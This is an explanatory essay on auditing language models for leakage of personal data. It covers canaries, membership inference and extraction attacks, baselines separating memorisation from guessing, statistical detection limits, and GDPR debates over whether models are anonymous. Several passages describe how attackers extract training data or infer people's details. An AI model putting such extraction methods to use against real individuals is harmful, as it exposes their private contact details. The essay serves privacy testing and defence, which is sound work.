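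Better canaries can also raise the floor. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used an automated search to design canaries for image models and obtained floors several times as high as those from earlier canaries. The improvement was less consistent at an ε of 1, where the added noise hid more of the signal.

The gap is largest when the developer adds very little noise. Carlini and colleagues found that private training reduced a canary's exposure from 31 bits to 2.8 even with an ε of a billion, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Clipping and a little noise may protect people much better than the proof can show, or the test may have been too weak to detect the remaining leakage.

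More recent evidence partly supports both explanations. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on Enron emails with so little noise that the proven μ, the single-number guarantee that Gomez and colleagues recommend, was about 13,000. A more realistic assumption about how often training used each email reduced it to about 570, still far above the μ of 5 that would allow almost perfect detection. Yet every existing type of canary they tried gave a measured μ below 1.35, the level at which an attacker can detect 75% of canaries with a false positive rate of 25%. Only canaries they designed themselves exceeded that level. A developer who had used only the older types might have concluded that the model was safe.

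### Do canaries behave like real personal data?

The main objection to canaries is that a string of random tokens is nothing like an email about a real person. This difference could distort the result in either direction. Random text produces large gradients, so it could be easier to memorise than ordinary text. But a model may be unable to learn text unlike anything it has seen before, particularly if fine-tuning can change only a small part of the model.

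Carlini and colleagues had already suggested choosing canaries to suit the question, with very unusual strings to approximate the worst case and more natural ones to represent typical data. Mitchell and colleagues tried to combine the two. They prompted Gemma 3 12B to write emails that an energy company's staff might have sent around 2000, and raised the temperature to make the wording stranger. They then added these canaries to the Enron emails and fine-tuned the same model on them with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of extra weights. For comparison, they tested random tokens, real Enron emails, and short self-introductions containing invented names, addresses and phone numbers.

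The best canary depended on the attack and on how the model was fine-tuned. For membership inference, the strangest emails were the easiest to detect, while random tokens were hard to detect unless the model saw 30 copies. For reconstructing the text, emails generated at moderate temperatures worked better than all the alternatives, including the self-introductions and the real emails. In a smaller model with very few trainable weights, the most natural canaries were the easiest to detect, but when training could change every weight, the model memorised random tokens too. A company that uses only one type of canary may therefore miss the leakage that matters most for its model.

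Some companies keep the fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic text generated with it. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues found in *The Canary's Echo* (2025) that canaries designed for attacking a model work poorly for auditing such text. Mitchell and colleagues got better results by training a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and attacking that model instead. They reconstructed some canaries this way, but membership inference worked much less well than with direct access to the original model.

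Another answer to the objection is to use random strings that are already in the training data. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point out that code and forum posts contain many such strings, including cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. A tester can generate any number of similar strings and check whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the real ones. This lets testers audit a model after training without inserting anything into its training data.

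The tester can also compare each real string with many decoys, which helps to distinguish large values of ε. With one decoy, the highest possible chance of picking the real string is 98.2% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8, and a small test can't tell these apart. With 31 decoys, the limits are 64% and 99%. (Here ε limits the effect of replacing one string with another, rather than adding or removing one.)

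The best attack on Pythia 12B had an AUC of 0.72 for strings from GitHub code in the training data, while attacks on strings from the Stack Exchange forums did barely better than chance. Using these strings avoids the objection that the tester planted them, but most are still not personal data, and a model may treat a hash very differently from a home address.

The biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted resemble real personal data much more closely, since each contains details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. The researchers also trained another model, with 8 billion parameters, on differently worded versions of each biography. When the number of copies was high, attackers who knew only a person's name could infer the other details more accurately from this model than from the one trained on identical copies. Varied wording is closer to how the web describes real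 people, so the usual practice of inserting identical canaries may understate the risk from an attacker who starts with just a name.

Canaries can also test for leaks that a search for matching strings would miss. Wei and colleagues inserted chats under random usernames. Each speaker played a character whose description was not in the training data. Given a description, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username out of ten up to 34% of the time for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for random guessing. When the researchers gave it the username and asked for the description, it did little better than chance.

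## Whether the model remembered or guessed

When a model produces Marta Quill's correct email address, it may have memorised the address in training, guessed it from her name and employer, or pieced it together from the prompt. Researchers disagree about how much of the leakage in published tests is memory. A developer can remove a memorised address by deleting Marta's data and retraining, but a model that has learned her employer's naming pattern will still guess the address correctly.

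### What a correct answer proves

Suppose Marta works for Northgate, a company whose email addresses all have the form first.last@northgate.example and whose phone numbers all begin with 01632 960. A tester trains one model on the company's emails and a second on the same emails with everything about Marta removed, then gives both models her name and employer and asks for her contact details. The second model's success rate is the baseline probability. The figures below are invented.

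| | Email address | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with her data | 92% | 2% |
| Baseline probability | 90% | 0.1% |
| Excess over the baseline | 2 points | 1.9 points |
| Share of successes due to her data | 2% | 95% |

The last row is the excess divided by the chance of success with Marta's data. A correct phone number is strong evidence of memorisation, because only one such success in twenty would have happened without her data. A correct email address is almost no evidence, although the excess is about the same. Readers need both rates as well as the excess, because a tester who publishes only the 92% success rate exaggerates the effect of training on Marta's data, while one who publishes only the excess hides that almost anyone using the model can get her email address.

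A high baseline can also hide memorisation. Even a model that had memorised every Northgate address could beat a 90% baseline by only 10 percentage points. Testers can avoid this problem by looking at people whose addresses break the pattern. If Marta's address were mq77@northgate.example, the baseline would be close to zero, and almost any success would suggest that the model had memorised it.

The baseline should be the best guess available without the person's data, as Francis and Wagner (2025) argue for anonymised tables in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*. An attacker who predicts that every construction worker in a table is male may be right 98% of the time, but anyone could do as well without the table, so comparing the attacker with a coin toss would wrongly suggest a serious leak. Francis and Wagner also revisit a 2014 attack on a model that predicted doses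 of the drug warfarin. The attack seemed to beat the baseline by 22%, but the gain fell to 3% when the baseline came from patients outside the training data.

Their account of the 2010 US census shows why people who break the pattern need separate attention. The Census Bureau had reported that an attack on its published tables could reveal people's race or ethnicity. Francis then got better results by guessing that everyone in a census block belonged to the block's largest group. That guess is wrong for everyone outside the largest group. When the Bureau looked only at those people, it could still predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

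### The cue-controlled study

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), by Luo, Chen and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to published leakage figures. The researchers tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, whose training data is public. From that data they took nearly 49,000 passages in 32 languages, each linking one person's name to an email address and a phone number.

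They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. Their cue score is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters found in both the answer and the prompt, divided by the length of the answer. They ignore capitals, punctuation and endings such as ".com", and score the two halves of an email address separately before averaging them. If the prompt mentions "Marta Quill of Northgate", her patterned address scores 1. If the prompt contains Northgate's fax number, 01632 960418, Marta's phone number scores 0.91, because ten of its eleven digits are in the prompt.

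In the main test, the researchers gave each model the 100 tokens before the address or number and used greedy sampling. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| | Recovered | Average cue score when recovered | Average cue score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When the cue score was below 0.5, the model recovered almost no email addresses. Many of the phone numbers it recovered came just after a nearly identical number, such as a fax number. Half were in French passages, which contained many such near-duplicates.

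The model did even worse when the prompt contained only a person's name, or a name and one other contact detail. It produced the right email address for 0.06% of these prompts, and 143 of the 172 correct addresses were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the person's name. The few correct phone numbers all came from prompts with an email address that contained the same digits. Eight membership inference attacks on passages containing email addresses did little better than chance.

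These results alone don't prove that the model was guessing. Marta's name appears next to her address in most emails, so even a memorised address would usually have a high cue score. Stronger evidence comes from 16,826 further cases with email addresses that were not in the training data. At every cue level, the model recovered details about as often in these cases as in those from the training data, so by the calculation in the first table, the share of successes due to memory was close to zero.

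Memorization was probably not exactly zero. The largest model produced an English phone number with a cue score of 0.20 and a Swedish one with a score of 0.33, both of which would be very hard to guess. When the researchers asked it for lists of contact details, it produced 2,074 real phone numbers and 140 real email addresses. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible because the success rate was about 0.3%. But that result needs a baseline too, since some random numbers in the right format will match real ones by chance.

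The attacker in this study was also fairly weak. In the tests aimed at particular people, the models gave one greedy answer per prompt, so the results leave out anything that only repeated sampling would have found. The researchers did not test fine-tuned models or attacks that use the weights. They repeated the main test on GPT-J-6B with the Enron emails, and the model recovered 333 addresses. The average cue score was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for the rest, a smaller gap than in the multilingual model.

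### Emails the model had never seen

Hayes and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they checked whether their method was counting lucky guesses. They compared 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B with 10,000 unseen emails from a collection for testing spam filters. They counted an email if the model had at least a 10% chance of completing it within a given number of queries. Even with a very large number of queries, they counted under 1% of the unseen emails and over 5% of the training emails. The share of unseen emails counted stayed practically zero up to 50,000 queries.

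The two findings are compatible because the targets were so different. Someone may be able to guess an email address from a name, but hardly anyone could guess the next 50 tokens of an email word for word. Hayes and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the model memorised emails, but not that it memorised the personal details in them. The comparison is also flawed because Enron's business emails may be easier or harder to predict than those in the spam collection, which could explain part of the gap. Unseen Enron emails would have been a fairer baseline.

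Several experiments described earlier also included a baseline, so the same calculation works for them.

| Test | With the data | Baseline | Share due to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in redacted Enron emails, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B | 40.5% | 1.4% | 97% |
| Enron passages, Pythia 2.8B, at least a 90% chance within 500,000 queries | 4.4% | 0.3% | 93% |
| Names in German hospital records, standard attack | 1,334 names | 719 names | 46% |
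| Details in synthetic financial documents | 11.3% | 10.0% | 12% |
| Names in German hospital records, reworded request | 17,725 names | 17,282 names | 2% |

The shares are rough estimates, but they range from almost none to almost all, so no single discount can correct every leakage figure published without a baseline.

### Training with and without one person

The ideal baseline is the same model trained without one person's data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score for each training document. Because training involves chance, they average over many models:

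counterfactual memorisation = average accuracy of models trained with the document − average accuracy of models trained without it.

Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. Training a new set of models for every document would be impractical, so the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The researchers could therefore use the same 400 models to score each of the two million documents in a collection.

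Unusual text, such as tables and passages in capital letters, scored highest. One announcement in capitals scored 0.65. Routine reports about stock options scored less than 0.04, because a model trained without one report could still predict it from near-copies.

Near-copies of personal data can make a low score misleading. If 20 emails quote Marta's signature, removing one hardly changes the model, so each email gets a low score even if the model has memorised her phone number. A test of Marta's risk must remove all 20 emails.

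The models in that study had only 112 million parameters. Even one extra training run is very expensive for a large commercial model, so researchers look for substitutes. One substitute is to train a single baseline model without a whole group of documents. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) used this approach for models that answer questions about images of documents. The baseline model could not produce many of the correct answers that two models, Donut and Pix2Struct, gave, so they had probably memorised those answers. For PaLI-3, trained on high-resolution images, the baseline model could also produce most of the answers.

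Another substitute is to compare people in the training data with similar people who were left out, as Wei and colleagues could do with their randomly inserted biographies. This requires only one model, but it gives an average for the group rather than a result for each person.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) describes a metric that needs no retraining. The metric divides the probability of a piece of text after its true prefix by the text's average probability after thousands of random passages from the training data. A low ratio means that the model gives the text a high probability after almost any passage. In a small experiment with 50 names, the ratio agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of 0.71. On the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90%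 of the sequences that a standard test would label as memorised were common text. The share was highest for the names of people, places and organisations, many of them famous.

However, this method would misjudge Marta's patterned address. The address is likely after her name and employer but very unlikely after a random passage, so the ratio would be high even if the model had guessed it. The method is useful for screening out famous names and stock phrases, but contact details need a baseline from people who are not in the training data.

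### What "without" means

Even a developer who retrains the model has to decide which text to delete. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages when they deleted only exact copies, and about 1% when they also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages. Deleting only exact copies had left some near-copies in the training data, and some passages were predictable, such as sequences of numbers.

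Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to complete a passage after training only on fragments of it. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated this result with a model that completed 74.4% of the test passages without having seen them word for word. If a company deletes Marta's original email but keeps the replies quoting it, its baseline may therefore be poor, because the model supposedly trained without her number has still learned it.

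A model can also combine memory with guessing. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* describes 177 email addresses that researchers could not extract soon after the model had trained on them, but could extract after it had trained on more text. When the researchers repeated the later training without text that shared names with these addresses, they could extract only 10 of them. The model had apparently retained something about the addresses but could complete most of them only after training on similar names.

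Marta's result can therefore depend on who else's data is in the training set. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of addresses in the training data tenfold and could then extract more than seven times as many of the original addresses.

### An experiment that could settle the question

One large experiment could show how much of the leakage from a given kind of model comes from memory. As in a canary test, researchers would invent several thousand people and add varied documents about a randomly chosen half of them to the pretraining data. Some people would have patterned email addresses and others random ones, and all would have random phone numbers. After the usual chat training, the researchers would attack the model with the same prompts for both halves, with and without cues, many times per person. Training a second model with the halves swapped would show whether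 the result depended on which people were included.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the model should recover patterned addresses about equally often for both halves, and almost no phone numbers for either. If it recovered clearly more phone numbers for the people in the training data than for the others, that would show that it can disclose personal details from memory without help from the prompt.

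The models built by Wei and colleagues come closest to this design, but they are small and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. A larger version could be affordable if the experiment shared a training run with other work. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data, and they found negligible interference between them.

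### Harms that don't depend on memory

Some critics think the dispute misses much of what matters. If a stalker obtains Marta's address, she is in the same danger whether the model remembered it or guessed it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to infer details such as location, income and sex from comments by real Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The comments were in the prompt, so the model didn't need to have memorised anything about the users, and an extraction test would have recorded no leak. Training data can create a similar risk. Wei and colleagues found that their model linked some usernames to descriptions that had never been in the training data.

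Supporters of the with-and-without comparison reply that publishing a dataset can't violate the privacy of someone who isn't in it. Francis and Wagner trace this principle to the first paper on differential privacy, which discusses the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Someone who knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman could work out her height from a table of average heights, even though she isn't in the table. If that counted as a privacy violation by the table's publisher, hardly anyone could publish useful statistics. This is a good argument that the publisher did nothing wrong, but an accurate inference can still harm the person concerned.

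Extraction rates also leave out false statements. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint about ChatGPT on behalf of a Norwegian man. The chatbot had falsely written that he had murdered two of his children, alongside true details such as his home town. An extraction test might count the home town but not the accusation, because the accusation was not in the training data. The GDPR covers false statements as well, since it gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such statements and may make them more common, since Ramesh and colleagues found that private training made models' factual claims less accurate.

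Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that privacy depends on context, including who shared the information and with whom, so they object to treating it as the protection of secret strings. Everyone in a village may know that the goalkeeper of the under-15s has epilepsy, and dozens of messages may mention it, but his family could still object if a chatbot told a future employer. A leakage probability can reflect part of this difference if the tester specifies who is asking. For a neighbour the baseline is close to 100%, and for the employer it may be close to zero. But the tester can't tell from the probability which of them ought to know. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly wrote for public use, which would rule out private emails such as Enron's.

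## What a failed attack shows about any one person

Suppose a company asks its model for Marta Quill's phone number 1,000 times and never gets it. In a second test, it asks once for each of 1,000 employees' numbers and again gets none. Neither test shows that Marta's number is safe. The first supports only a much weaker claim, and the second gives very little information about her.

### What zero leaks can rule out

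If the chance of a leak is q per query, then N independent queries all fail with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 queries without a leak, the limit is 0.3%. If Marta's true chance were 0.3%, a test of this size would find no leak one time in twenty. If it were 0.2%, the test would find no leak more than one time in eight, so the company can't rule out 0.2%.

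| Queries without a leak | 95% upper limit on the chance per query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

Even with a limit of 0.3% per query, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries could have a 95% chance of getting the number. To show that this attacker has less than a 1% chance, the company needs about 300,000 queries without a leak. A developer can avoid most of this work by calculating the chance of a leak from token probabilities, but each calculation covers only one prompt.

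The formula assumes independent trials. Repeated random samples from one prompt are independent, but trials on different texts often aren't. Suppose the company tests 1,000 emails that come from 50 threads, and all 20 emails in a thread quote the same signature. A model that has memorised the signature will probably complete it in all 20 emails, and a model that hasn't will fail in all 20. The company then has only 50 trials, and the upper limit is about 6%. For texts that are related but not identical, a common approximation is

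effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of texts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 emails are worth about 95 trials and the limit is about 3%. A tester who finds no leaks can't estimate ρ from the results, because they are all the same. The cautious choice is to count each group as one trial.

### The limit covers only one attack

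More trials make the result more precise for the attack in use, but they don't measure how well an untried attack would work. Before Nasr and colleagues found the input that made ChatGPT output training text 150 times as often, a tester could have run the older attack a million times and published a precise figure that was far too low.

Even small changes to an attack can affect how many training records it detects. Brännvall and colleagues cite a membership inference attack that compared a fine-tuned language model with a reference model, a similar model trained for the comparison. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 18.9% of training records when the two models' data came from the same source and 4.9% when the data came from different sources. In their own tests on images, one version of an attack detected 12.9% of training records with 64 reference models and 2.7% with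 eight.

The failure of one kind of attack is also weak evidence that other kinds will fail. In their 2025 paper on membership inference, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a training text and how easily they could extract it. Liu and colleagues found that a fine-tuned GPT-2 was likely to produce some Enron email fragments even though fine-tuning had hardly changed their probability. Fine-tuning had made other fragments far more probable, but the model was still unlikely to produce them. A company that has tried only membership inference therefore can't promise Marta that an attacker won't extract her number.

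### Validating a test like a laboratory measurement

A laboratory that finds no trace of a substance in a sample faces a similar problem, because its instrument may not be sensitive enough to detect it. Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE argued in November 2026 that testers should validate re-identification tests as laboratories validate their methods. Testers would state the test's detection limit (the smallest amount of leakage it could reliably find), its bias (any systematic tendency to report too much or too little) and the uncertainty of the result.

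The main example is a membership inference test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. The tester applies it to 1,000 training records. If the model leaks nothing, the test will still flag one record on average. It will flag three or more 8.0% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the tester needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

The next table assumes the attack flags every leaking record, meaning every record whose presence in the training data it can detect.

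| Leaking records among the 1,000 | Chance of four or more flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

If Marta's record is the only one that leaks, the test will miss the leak 92% of the time, even though the attack always flags her. The tester sees one or two flags and can't tell hers from a false alarm.

If a model has memorised nothing about 1,000 employees, an extraction attack that makes one guess at the last three digits of each phone number will be right about once by chance. One correct number is therefore no evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't rule it out either.

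A real attack will also miss some leaking records. If it flags half of them, the 1,000 records must include 12 that leak for the test to have a 95% chance of reaching four flags. If it flags a tenth, they must include 67. Testers often want to generalise from the 1,000 records to a larger collection, and then they have to express the detection limit as a share of records. Brännvall and colleagues calculate this limit as 0.67% for an attack that flags every leaking record, 1.35% for one that flags half and 6.8% for one that flags a tenth.

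These calculations assume that the tester knows the false positive rate exactly, but in practice testers estimate it from records that weren't in the training data. If the attack flags one of 1,000 such records, the tester needs seven flags among the training records instead of four, and the detection limit for a perfect attack rises from 0.67% to 1.2%. Trying several attacks or thresholds and choosing one afterwards further increases the chance of a false alarm, so testers should choose the attack and threshold in advance.

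A larger test can detect leakage that affects a smaller share of records, but it may miss more people. The table shows this for a perfect attack with the same false positive rate of one in a thousand.

| Records tested | Flags needed | Detection limit as a share | Detection limit in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | 13.1 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | 36.4 |

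A company that tests 100,000 people can truthfully report a much lower detection limit, as a share of people tested, than one that tests 1,000, but about five times as many people could be exposed without the test reliably showing it. Reducing false positives helps more than testing more people. With 1,000 records and a false positive rate of one in 10,000, two flags are enough to indicate leakage, and the limit falls to 4.6 records.

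### How to find out what a test can detect

Testers can't know an attack's sensitivity until they try it on cases where they know the answer. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of Anonymeter, a tool for testing synthetic data. Its developers built artificial releases in which a known share of the records were copies of the originals, then checked whether the measured risk rose with that share. For one of the tool's three attacks, the measured risk did not rise with the share on two of the datasets. Without this check, users could have mistaken a fault in the tool for evidence that their data was safe.

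Laboratories must meet explicit requirements of this kind. Under European rules, a screening method for residues in food-producing animals may wrongly pass at most 5% of samples that break the limit. For drinking water, the method must be able to measure levels at least as low as 30% of the legal limit. If a regulator allowed at most 0.1% of records to leak and applied a similar 30% rule, a test would have to detect leakage of 0.03%. That would take about 10,000 records, even with a perfect attack that raised no false alarms.

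Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with laboratories. A water sample behaves much like the reference samples a laboratory used to validate its method, but an attack that works on one model may fail on another with different data or training settings. Their best answer is to plant canaries in the model the company intends to release. If the attack can't find canaries the model should easily memorise, its failure to find real people is poor evidence that the model doesn't leak their data. If it finds 80% of them, the tester can estimate its sensitivity on that model, provided real personal data behaves like the canaries.

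Even a sensitive attack can give a biased result. The result is too low if the tester chooses records that are more typical than those of the people most at risk. It can be too high if the training and comparison records differ in some obvious way, such as their dates, because the attack may detect that difference.

### How an average can hide one person

The invented companies in the next table each have 1,000 employees and the same average leakage.

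| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak per query | 0.1% for everyone | 90% for one person, 0.01% for each of the others |
| Average | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected leaks from ten queries per person | 10 | 10 |
| Where they come from | about ten people | nine from one person |

If each company publishes only the average, its employees can't tell which situation they are in. Ten queries per person would reveal the difference, but only if the tester records whose number the model produced. If Company B tests a random 100 of its 1,000 employees, it will leave out the exposed person nine times in ten, so it will probably find nothing.

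One query per person isn't enough to rule out a high chance of a leak for any particular person. If a company queries a model once about each of its 1,000 employees and finds no leaks, the upper limit on the average chance of a leak is 0.3% at 95% confidence. But if one employee's data had a 90% chance of leaking, a single query would still find nothing one time in ten, so the company can't rule out a 90% chance for any particular employee at that confidence level.

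Real risks can be just as uneven. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, studied defences with no useful formal guarantee. In one case, according to Brännvall and colleagues, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detected 4% of the training records overall but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Across five case studies, Aerni and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by up to a factor of ten. Those evaluations used weak attacks and did not measure the risk to the most vulnerable records.

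Measuring one record's risk directly takes a lot of computing power, because a tester needs on the order of 1,000 training runs to estimate a 0.1% rate of false flags for that record. Aerni and colleagues suggest using fewer runs, each with several canaries designed to resemble the most vulnerable records. This gives a good idea of the risk to an unusually exposed person, but it can't show whether Marta is one.

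An average can also hide the sensitive part of a single document. If Marta's email contains 200 ordinary words and one phone number, it could have a low overall score even if the model has learned the number. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) reports that membership scores for whole passages did not correlate strongly with the scores of the private tokens in them. In the two highest-scoring passages, the model had mainly memorised words that weren't private. *EL-MIA* (2025) therefore tests individual details, such as names, dates of birth and phone numbers, instead of whole documents.

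One person's risk can change when a company deletes other people's data. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the 10% of records most exposed to membership inference and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe then became exposed to the same attack, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left. A reassuring result for Marta may therefore not apply to a later version of the model, even if her data hasn't changed.

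### How powerful is membership inference on language models?

Early tests on large language models mostly found very little. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five fairly simple attacks on pretraining data, and in most settings these did little better than guessing. This may have been because language models are naturally hard to attack, since they are usually trained on each text only once, or because the attacks were too weak. Duan and colleagues noted that stronger attacks might do better.

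Other researchers had reported much more success, with AUCs of around 0.8, but many of those results came from a flaw in the tests. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* that researchers had mostly collected their comparison texts after the model was trained, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text without detecting memorisation. Das and colleagues outperformed the attacks being evaluated on eight published test collections with a method that did not use the model at all.

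The 2025 study by Hayes and colleagues avoided this flaw by dividing the same web text at random. It used an attack called LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), which trains many reference models, each on a random half of the data. The attacker then checks whether the target model predicts a given text more like the reference models that trained on it or more like those that didn't. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack and training sets of up to 50 million texts, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000 texts.

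The attack clearly beat guessing, so the early failures were partly due to weak methods. But its success was limited and hard to predict. With a typical amount of training data for each model's size, the AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.654 for one with 604 million. A developer who had tested only the 489-million-parameter model might have concluded that models of this kind hardly leak. Repetition also raised the AUC, from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

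To examine the results for individual texts, Hayes and colleagues then trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random order of the texts. The overall AUC was about 0.75 and varied very little between copies, but the verdicts on single texts varied much more. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the training texts were split about evenly across the copies and were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The verdicts on 39.8% of the training texts were split at least as evenly as 28 to 72.

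If the attack fails to flag someone's text, that can be weak evidence that the text wasn't in the training data. Suppose Marta's email was in the training data and is one of the texts that the attack flags half the time. Suppose also that the attack would flag a similar email from outside the training data 2% of the time. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her email was there, and gets no flag, should lower that estimate only to 34%. The company learns equally little from the missing flag, even though it can correctly say that the attack's average performance is stable.

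The largest of these models had about a billion parameters. Training 128 copies of a current commercial model would cost far too much, so developers must use weaker attacks or canaries on the models that matter most. Weaker attacks have improved. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes one that needs no reference models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 32.0% of the scientific papers in Pythia 2.8B's training data, compared with 20.1% for earlier methods.

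An attack's success can depend on how the model was fine-tuned. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces an attack that concentrates on tokens the model predicts wrongly. The attack detected 82.6% of the news articles used to fine-tune GPT-2 when training could change every weight, but only 1.5% when the developer used LoRA. This is good evidence that LoRA reduces this risk. However, Mitchell and colleagues detected well-designed canaries in models fine-tuned with LoRA, so a company shouldn't treat 1.5% as an upper limit.

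### Testing models without a formal guarantee

Most developers can't replace tests with a proven guarantee, because one strong enough to be useful makes models less capable. Brännvall and colleagues describe tests as the main empirical evidence for models that have no guarantee. The other option is indirect evidence, such as the amount of training data or how much better the model predicts its training text than new text. A large gap in prediction is a sign of leakage, but a small gap doesn't show that a model is safe.

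Tests provide the best available evidence of leakage, and they are particularly useful for comparing models. If a company runs the same strong attack before and after removing duplicate documents, and the leakage rate falls from 5% to 0.2%, removing the duplicates almost certainly helped. A well-validated test can also rule out widespread leakage. But it may not be sensitive enough to show that one person's risk is tiny, and data protection law protects every individual.

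Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD with little noise protected data better than all the other defences they compared, even though its proven guarantee was too loose to be useful. A developer could therefore train this way and test the result, instead of training normally and relying only on a failed attack.

A company that wants to reassure Marta has to test Marta's data. It can calculate the chance of a leak for every employee under several prompts, then repeatedly attack the most exposed people with its best methods. If it relies on sampling alone, it needs more queries per person than the 3/N rule gives, because the limits must hold for everybody at once. For 95% confidence about all 1,000 employees, the upper limit on each person's chance of a leak is about 9.9/N. Showing that nobody's chance exceeds 0.1% therefore takes about 9,900 queries per person, or nearly ten million in total,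 with no leaks.

The company also has to do this while it still has the training data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that finds no significant leakage on average, releases its model and is later asked by one person to erase their data. If the company has deleted the training data by then, it can no longer train a model without that person's records for comparison, and its old average is little help in answering the request.

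## How small a likelihood data protection law requires

The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, a company can store, sell or publish its weights without a legal basis, and Marta Quill can't demand that anyone remove her phone number from them. If it isn't, keeping the weights counts as processing personal data, and a company that downloads them takes on duties towards people it may never have heard of. Whether a model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of it. No European court or data protection authority has set a numerical threshold for that likelihood for AI models.

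The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers a developer that unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes the model anonymous. The board concludes that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, and that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The GDPR would still cover the training and any personal data that users type in. A developer with legally doubtful training data therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous.

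### Three views of what a model contains

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. A model splits Marta's name into tokens, perhaps "Mar", "ta", "Qu" and "ill", and training adjusts billions of weights to capture how such fragments relate. No single token or weight refers to Marta. The authority contrasted this with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data when someone can use them to identify a particular person. It added that a correct answer doesn't prove storage, because a model can produce a true statement by coincidence. It also argued that extraction attacks may take more effort than the law requires anyone to consider.

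Hamburg's position would still give people some protection. The authority accepts that the GDPR covers training, prompts and outputs, so Marta could ask the operator of a chatbot to stop it from giving out her number. The position would also spare a small firm that has downloaded an open model from erasure requests it has no practical way to carry out.

The argument about tokens is hard to reconcile with the evidence on memorisation. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with its first few words. The model had split that book into tokens too, and the match is too long to be a coincidence. Hamburg's point about coincidence is stronger for contact details. Luo and colleagues found that models recovered email addresses about equally often whether or not the addresses were in the training data. The evidence therefore supports Hamburg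 for some kinds of data, but not as a general rule.

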